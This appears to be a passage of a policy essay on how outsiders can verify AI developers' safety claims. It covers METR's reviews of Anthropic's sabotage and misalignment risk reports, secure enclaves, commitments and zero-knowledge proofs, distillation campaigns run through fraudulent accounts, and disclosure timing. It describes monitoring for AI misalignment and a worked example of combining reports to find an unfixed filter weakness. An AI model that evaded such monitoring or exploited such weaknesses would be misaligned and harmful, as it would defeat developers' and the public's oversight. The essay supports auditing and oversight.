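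Honest mistakes are harder to deal with. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. An executive relying on the company's summary of the survey would have signed a false statement in good faith. Someone outside the company had to look at the evidence to find the error.

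### A reviewer who reads the unredacted report

A developer can show the full report to a trusted reviewer, who then tells the public whether the missing parts change the conclusion. METR has done this for Anthropic several times. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, along with an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

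A reviewer can also reject a report's argument but accept its conclusion. The February report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR found this argument inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. METR published its review of the version it first received alongside an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the criticism had changed.

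The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, which means a model pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of this claim. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report.

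Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Some examples that appeared only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could have trusted the monitoring too much, and the review corrects this without releasing the examples.

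Readers still can't see the examples or decide whether they would draw the same conclusion from them. The reviewers hadn't inspected the monitoring system either. They could tell that the public version left out unfavourable evidence, but they had no independent way to find out whether the internal version was also incomplete.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. But the public would probably never have heard of a vetoed review, so the published reviews may be the more favourable ones. A reviewer could reduce this problem by announcing each review before starting it.

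### More access for METR, less evidence for readers

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that from October 15, six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team, and that they had company hardware and desks. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

A company can let outside reviewers publish their conclusions and still redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, so it published a table of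 the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing the information.

Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, so its motive could be commercial, safety-related or both.

METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was better placed to judge this than in October, when its reviewers had seen only one document. But the public has to trust METR more than before, because it can examine less of what persuaded METR.

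Gyges (2026) argues in a September essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR may not deserve that much trust. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and notes that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gives METR.

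METR's reviews have repeatedly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which is some evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever the company writes. But in these cases it agreed that the overall risk was low, so its criticism didn't threaten a product. Nobody knows whether METR would keep its access if it concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a model.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

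Reviewers see the developer's secrets and promise to keep them. A *secure enclave* is meant to make that promise unnecessary. It is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. A developer can put its model inside, an evaluator can add its test, and only the agreed result comes out.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a very small trial. The public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test. The trial went as follows:

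1. Each side provided a mock version of its material, with the right format but invented contents.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation program using the mock versions, and submitted it with rules for its inputs, outputs and running conditions.
3. Both sides read the program, approved it and signed it.
4. The hardware produced a signed record of the software loaded on it, which each side could compare with what it had approved.
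5. Both sides sent in their real material through encrypted channels. The enclave ran the program, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

This is close to how a validation server works, except that both sides have information to keep secret. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The computer took 1 minute and 11 seconds to load the material, run the test and return the result. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, which would probably take longer if the secrets were real.

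The people reading the program need to catch any leaks, because the enclave will run the program even if it leaks. A score reported to 16 digits, for example, could carry about six characters of a secret question. The two sides can prevent this by agreeing that only a whole-number percentage may leave the enclave.

They also have to trust the chip's maker and whoever checks its signed record. In the trial, NVIDIA and Microsoft ran the checking services. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have broken earlier secure hardware, for instance by inducing faults or inferring secrets from side effects such as timing. The trial also left the model's internal design visible to the outside researcher, which a developer with a new design might not accept.

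In 2026, the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

This shows that a large company's lawyers and security staff can agree to such a test. But Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and the test ran on Google's cloud service. The enclave should protect the prompts from the owner of the machines, but an evaluator with a very sensitive test might prefer machines that the tested company doesn't own.

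In the earlier virology example, the evaluator had to show its questions to the developer so that the developer could retrain and test the model. An enclave could keep those questions secret, but the 2024 trial ran a model without retraining it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* cautions that such tools probably have to become more efficient and less burdensome before evaluators can rely on them at scale. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' material, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

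### Fixing an answer in advance

Using an enclave doesn't establish whether the developer has put in the model it sells or a tamer one. A *cryptographic commitment* can help, because it binds the developer to a particular file without revealing the file.

The method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and with a sound hash function nobody can find a second file that produces the same string. A developer combines its file with a long random number, hashes them together and publishes the resulting string. Later it can show someone the file and the random number, and that person can recompute the string. If it matches the published one, the file hasn't changed.

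The random number stops readers from guessing the score. A test with 322 questions has only 323 possible scores, and without the random number a computer could try all of them in a fraction of a second.

A developer could make a commitment to a model's weights, so that a later check would show whether the released version was the one tested. It could also commit to the result that would trigger stronger safeguards, if it had a good reason to keep that threshold secret. An evaluator could commit to its questions before receiving a model, so that it could not swap them unnoticed afterwards.

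The evaluator could also arrange the strings for its questions in a tree, combine each pair into a new string until only one remains, and publish that one. To prove that a question was on a 322-question test, it would then need to reveal only that question, its random number and about nine other strings. If a public lottery chose which question to reveal, the evaluator couldn't pick an unusually impressive one.

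A commitment proves only that someone fixed a file by a certain date. The file's contents could be false, and the same person could have committed to other files. For example, a developer could commit separately to thresholds of 50%, 60% and 70%, then reveal whichever one suited the result. To prevent this, an independent body could keep a public register that accepts only one commitment for each model and purpose.

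### Proving that a computation happened

A developer can use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show that it carried out a particular computation without revealing the private numbers that went into it. For example, it could commit to a model's weights and then prove that the committed model gave a certain answer. Outsiders could check the proof without seeing the weights.

Many systems turn the computation into a claim that two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree d can be equal at no more than d points. If the checker compares them at one point, chosen at random from p possibilities, a false claim passes with probability at most d/p. With d at one million and p at 2^128, that is less than 1 in 10^32. The developer must commit to its polynomials before anyone chooses the point, because otherwise it could choose polynomials that agree there. It also mixes in random numbers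 so that nobody can learn anything about the weights from the values it reveals.

The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model. The paper proposes a method that needs only milliseconds but relies on weaker assumptions than ordinary cryptography does.

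In November 2026, Anthropic and several academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that keeps the stronger kind of guarantee. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. The right-hand column below scales this overhead to a test with as many questions as the virology test, assuming each question and answer together total 1,024 tokens.

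| | One request | 322 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the proofs on one H100 chip | About 9 seconds | About 50 minutes |
| Size of the proofs | 18.78 MB | About 6 GB |
| Checking them on one processor thread | About 21 seconds | About 1.9 hours |

Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests, so it is already practical for a developer to prove the results of a short test. Long reasoning is harder to prove because, at the same speed, an answer of 65,536 tokens, the limit in the Beam tests, would take about 10 minutes, and 322 of them would take more than two days on one chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) also finds that a system reaches the limit of its memory capacity before the limit of its data-transfer speed, so very long answers might not fit in memory at all.

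Proving every answer would take far too much computing, because FlashProve needs about 72 times as much per chip as running the model, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. But outsiders could ask for proofs of a random sample. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of these requests more than 99% of the time, and the company couldn't produce a valid proof for it.

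Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. For evaluators, the most useful check would be whether customers are getting the tested model. This works only if the tested and public models have the same weights. A version trained not to refuse requests has different weights, so it would need its own commitment and some evidence of how it is related to the public model.

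A valid proof also doesn't show whether the test was good, whether the developer had trained the model on the questions, or how many runs with worse results the developer left out. Someone has to check the software too. FlashProve includes a proof, written in the proof assistant Lean, that its protocol is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

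Google used a zero-knowledge proof in 2026 when it disclosed estimates of what a quantum computer would need to attack widely used cryptography. Such a proof can show that a company has a design of the stated size that works on test inputs, without revealing it to attackers. The estimate of how large a real machine must be still depends on assumptions about hardware, which the proof can't confirm.

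### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

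On December 2, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) recounts. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. When officials describe a secret finding in two different ways, readers have no way to tell which description is right.

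The companies' behaviour is some evidence that the weaknesses are real. Both are moving their systems to newer, *post-quantum* standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, an expense they would be unlikely to take on for a discovery they didn't believe in. The newer standards rest on different mathematics, which the companies say doesn't share the weaknesses.

Most defenders can act on this without knowing the method, because the advice is to move to the new standards whichever older algorithm is weak. But an organisation that can't replace everything at once can't tell which systems to replace first. Evaluators who use secure enclaves have a similar problem, because the hardware identifies itself with digital signatures and nobody has said publicly whether the weaknesses affect the kind it uses.

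Anthropic had been much more open about earlier discoveries. In July 2026 it described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher, which its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. Neither attack affected a system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details for other cryptographers to check without endangering anyone.

In December the companies had fewer ways to prove their claim. If an attack can forge signatures, outsiders can supply a key and ask for a forgery. This demonstrates the attack without exposing the method, but it reveals which algorithm is weak. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals the algorithm, because checkers need to know exactly what is being proved. An attack that only makes codebreaking somewhat faster is even harder to demonstrate.

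The December 5 statement doesn't include a cryptographic commitment, but each company could still publish a hash of its full findings, which would reveal neither the algorithm nor the method. Once the internet has moved to the new standards and the details are safe to release, cryptographers could use the hashes to check that the companies hadn't changed their account in the meantime.

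## Keeping account of repeated releases and deciding when secrecy ends

Most releases, unlike the hash of a secret finding, reveal a little about what is being kept secret, and these disclosures add up. While a model is on sale, its developer, outside testers and governments may all publish reports on it, and customers may send it millions of questions. Someone has to keep track of what outsiders could learn by combining the reports and the model's answers, and decide when a secret no longer needs to be kept.

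### Why a review board wasn't enough in 2010

Statistical agencies usually have one central body clear releases. At the Census Bureau this is the Disclosure Review Board, which grew out of a panel the Bureau set up in 1981 to check public microdata. Cleared products carry an approval number, so staff can trace what the Bureau has already released. A central board can also notice when two departments are about to publish overlapping tables, which each might miss on its own.

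The Bureau had this board in 2010, and its census tables still exposed people. Its rules mostly covered what a single table could show, and it relied on swapping for the rest. No single table for the Alabama block gave all 16 residents' full records, but four tables together nearly did. A list of past releases would have included all four without revealing the danger, because the Bureau had no way to add up what they disclosed.

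Differential privacy provided a way to add up the privacy lost across releases, but the 2026 order prevents the Bureau from using it in official products. The Bureau can still limit the number of estimates it releases, as it does in research data centers. Such a limit counts a national average the same as a figure about three firms, but reviewers can at least use it to decide when to look more closely.

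### Four reports on one model

Suppose four organisations report on the same AI model, and one of its filters has a serious weakness that the developer hasn't fixed yet. All four organisations want to hide which topic that filter covers.

The developer lists the topics it tested but withholds the failure rates. The first evaluator, which used the same 225 prompts, publishes the failures but replaces the topic names with letters.

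| Developer's topics | Prompts | Evaluator's topics | Prompts | Requests the filter missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 45 | A | 60 | 3 |
| Toxins | 40 | B | 45 | 1 |
| Checks on DNA orders | 60 | C | 80 | 4 |
| Network attacks | 80 | D | 40 | 12 |

Only one topic in each list has 40 prompts, so topic D must be toxins, and the filter for toxins misses 30% of requests. Researchers used the same kind of matching to identify Governor Weld's medical records.

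The other two reports add to the risk. The second evaluator names no topics and gives no rates, but describes the style of request that the weakest filter tends to miss. A government institute says only that the worst weakness was still there on the day of release. Someone who reads all four reports knows which topic to try, roughly how to ask, and that the request will probably work.

The first evaluator could have published percentages without the number of prompts. A rate of 30% could mean 12 out of 40, 18 out of 60 or 24 out of 80. No whole number out of 45 gives 30%, so readers could still rule out virology, but they couldn't tell which of the other three topics was the weak one. They also couldn't calculate a margin of error, though the evaluator could help them estimate one by saying that each topic had between 40 and 80 prompts.

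A reviewer only needs to test each new draft against all the other reports together, because someone with all the reports knows at least as much as someone with only a few. This avoids checking every combination of two or more reports, of which there are 11 for four reports and 1,013 for ten. The test has to include drafts that other organisations haven't published yet, since several reports on a new model may come out within weeks of each other.

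### Who could hold a common record

A shared record would need a list of what each organisation has published or plans to publish, and a list of what each is withholding. Without the second list, the person keeping the record couldn't tell when two reports together had revealed a secret. Thieves would also want that list, so its entries should describe each secret without revealing it. For example, the entry "the topic with the weakest filter" is enough for a reviewer to spot the problem in the table above, without naming the topic as "toxins".

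The developer could keep the record most easily, because it often sees evaluators' drafts before publication. But keeping the record would give it another reason to object to results it dislikes, and outsiders couldn't check whether the reason was real. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, so it already has some of the necessary arrangements, but it represents the developers. A government institute can keep secrets well, although evaluators in other countries might not want to send it their drafts.

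An independent body would probably be the best choice, much as IBBIS holds the sensitive data behind the *Science* paper on DNA screening. It could warn the organisations about a conflict and suggest the smallest change that would fix it, but it could not stop anyone publishing. The organisations would first need to describe their secrets in the same terms. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, an account of a meeting on outside access, reports that access, risk and suitable safeguards still have no shared working definitions.

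### Copying a model through millions of questions

Answers from a model accumulate too. Researchers have shown that individually harmless answers can combine into harmful help. Something similar can happen when people combine systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cautions that AI agents and specialised biological software may together have abilities that aren't apparent when testers evaluate each separately.

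The largest known cases of accumulation involve *distillation*, training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation copies what a model can do, whereas the attack by Carlini and colleagues recovered some of a model's actual numbers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

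Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such a request could look innocent on its own, and the distillation attack became apparent only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

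The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were much larger.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure given |
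| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

Anthropic had earlier given US lawmakers a figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare. The periods overlap, so the two figures can't be added.

Few of the accused companies seem to have replied. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* covered the February accusations. Chen and Zhang (2026) noted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba hadn't answered a June request for comment from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese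 AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and said that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime itself of buying records of other people's exchanges with Claude.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also made accusations that month. Their joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named six companies, including all those in the table except Xiaomi. China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory and credited the country's AI progress to its own technological strength. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the ministry didn't address the allegations about each company.

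Tian is right that distillation is common, as Anthropic agrees, but that doesn't answer the charge that the companies used fake accounts. But outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's evidence, which consists of internet addresses, request records and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the February findings to argue for limits on exporting advanced chips to China. The number of exchanges is probably more reliable than the account of who was behind them or how much the companies' models gained.

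Copying a model is both a commercial problem and a hazard, because the copy doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. If so, blocking every dangerous question wouldn't stop those capabilities from spreading.

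### Why a query budget is hard to set

A budget of questions for each user would work very differently from the budget of privacy loss that the Census Bureau gave each release.

Unlike epsilon, the number of questions a user asks is a very poor measure of risk. Copying a model may take millions of answers, but someone stuck on one step of a dangerous procedure may need only one answer. A limit low enough to stop that person would make the model useless to everyone else.

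Users can also open more accounts. The campaigns Anthropic described in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit of 1,000 per account would have made little difference. Xiaomi's averaged about 270 per account over 20 days, or 13 a day, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed. The privacy budget avoids this problem because the agency counts everything it releases, whoever reads it.

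Users can also take their questions to other developers' models. Anthropic says that when Fable's safeguards got in the way, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model. In a separate case, a platform for life scientists sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. If ten companies each allowed 1,000 questions, a user could ask 10,000. By contrast, only one agency holds the full confidential census file, so it can keep a complete account of what it publishes from that file.

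Companies could instead look for groups of accounts that act together. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation before it acts, because new accounts replace those it bans individually. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across AI developers, cloud companies and resellers. A White House memorandum from April also calls for more information sharing between government and industry, according to a commentary from Fudan University. Sharing this information would create something like a common record of queries, but it could expose a lot about innocent customers. Companies could share signs that accounts are connected, such as payment details and timing, and leave out what people asked.

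Some defences would also hurt honest researchers. An academic who asks a model each question on a 322-question test 100 times to find rare answers would send 32,200 nearly identical requests, which looks a lot like distillation. The US agencies advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers, which is a form of noise infusion. If a developer did this to the academic by mistake, the published scores would be wrong and nobody outside the company would know why.

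Anthropic also has Claude summarise its reasoning before responding, to make stolen transcripts less useful. This coarsens the output and removes some of the evidence that helps evaluators explain a model's failures. Evaluators therefore need a separate, vetted channel where they can send many requests and get unaltered answers.

### Three rules for ending secrecy

Keeping account of releases becomes harder as the list of secrets grows, so some secrets should expire. The National Archives opens individual US census records 72 years after the census. The Census Bureau and the Archives agreed on this period in 1952, and Congress wrote it into law in 1978. The 1950 records opened in April 2022, and the 2020 records should open in 2092, when most of the adults in them will be dead. Some people counted as children may still be alive when their records open, since a ten-year-old in the 1950 census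 would have been 82 in 2022.

Software researchers use much shorter deadlines. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker fixes it in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that people can install the fix. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway. The deadline pushes companies to fix flaws that they might otherwise leave in place, but publishing can also give attackers a working method before a fix exists.

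The Frontier Model Forum's rule for weaknesses in AI models allows wider sharing after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months. This is more flexible than either of the approaches above, but also weaker, because it permits sharing without requiring it. A developer could keep an embarrassing failure secret indefinitely, whereas under Project Zero the people who found the flaw control when it is disclosed.

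All three rules have problems when applied to AI. A 72-year wait would outlast a model report's usefulness. A 90-day deadline suits a weak filter on the developer's own servers, but a dangerous laboratory procedure has no fix, and waiting doesn't reliably make it safe. Publishing only after a fix can also reveal too much, because if a developer usually publishes weaknesses within a few months, a long silence suggests that one is still unfixed. A fixed date avoids this because everyone knows it in advance.

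It would make sense to set a date for each withheld item when the report comes out, and to require a decision on that date about whether to release it. The developer could extend the secrecy but would have to give an outside reviewer a reason. Unlike the Project Zero deadline, this wouldn't force anyone to publish a method that still works.

### When open models catch up

Twelve months may be too long to keep some information secret. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model with a similar ability before the 12 months ended, and distillation might shorten the delay further.

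A review should start when an openly available model reaches the withheld capability, even if the next scheduled review is months away. A similar score on a general biology test isn't enough to show this, because the open model might have been trained on the questions, or might answer factual questions correctly but be unable to do the task. An evaluator should test both models on the specific task that the developer withheld, with the safeguards off and with equal effort to get the best performance from each.

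When an open model matches a closed model's capability, that should trigger a review rather than automatic publication, because it can justify publishing one item but keeping another secret. Hiding that the closed model could do the task now achieves little, and health officials and security teams need to know that anyone can download a model that does it. But a technique for drawing out that ability may have become more dangerous, because the closed model's developer could watch for it and block it, while nobody can do that for downloaded copies of the open model.
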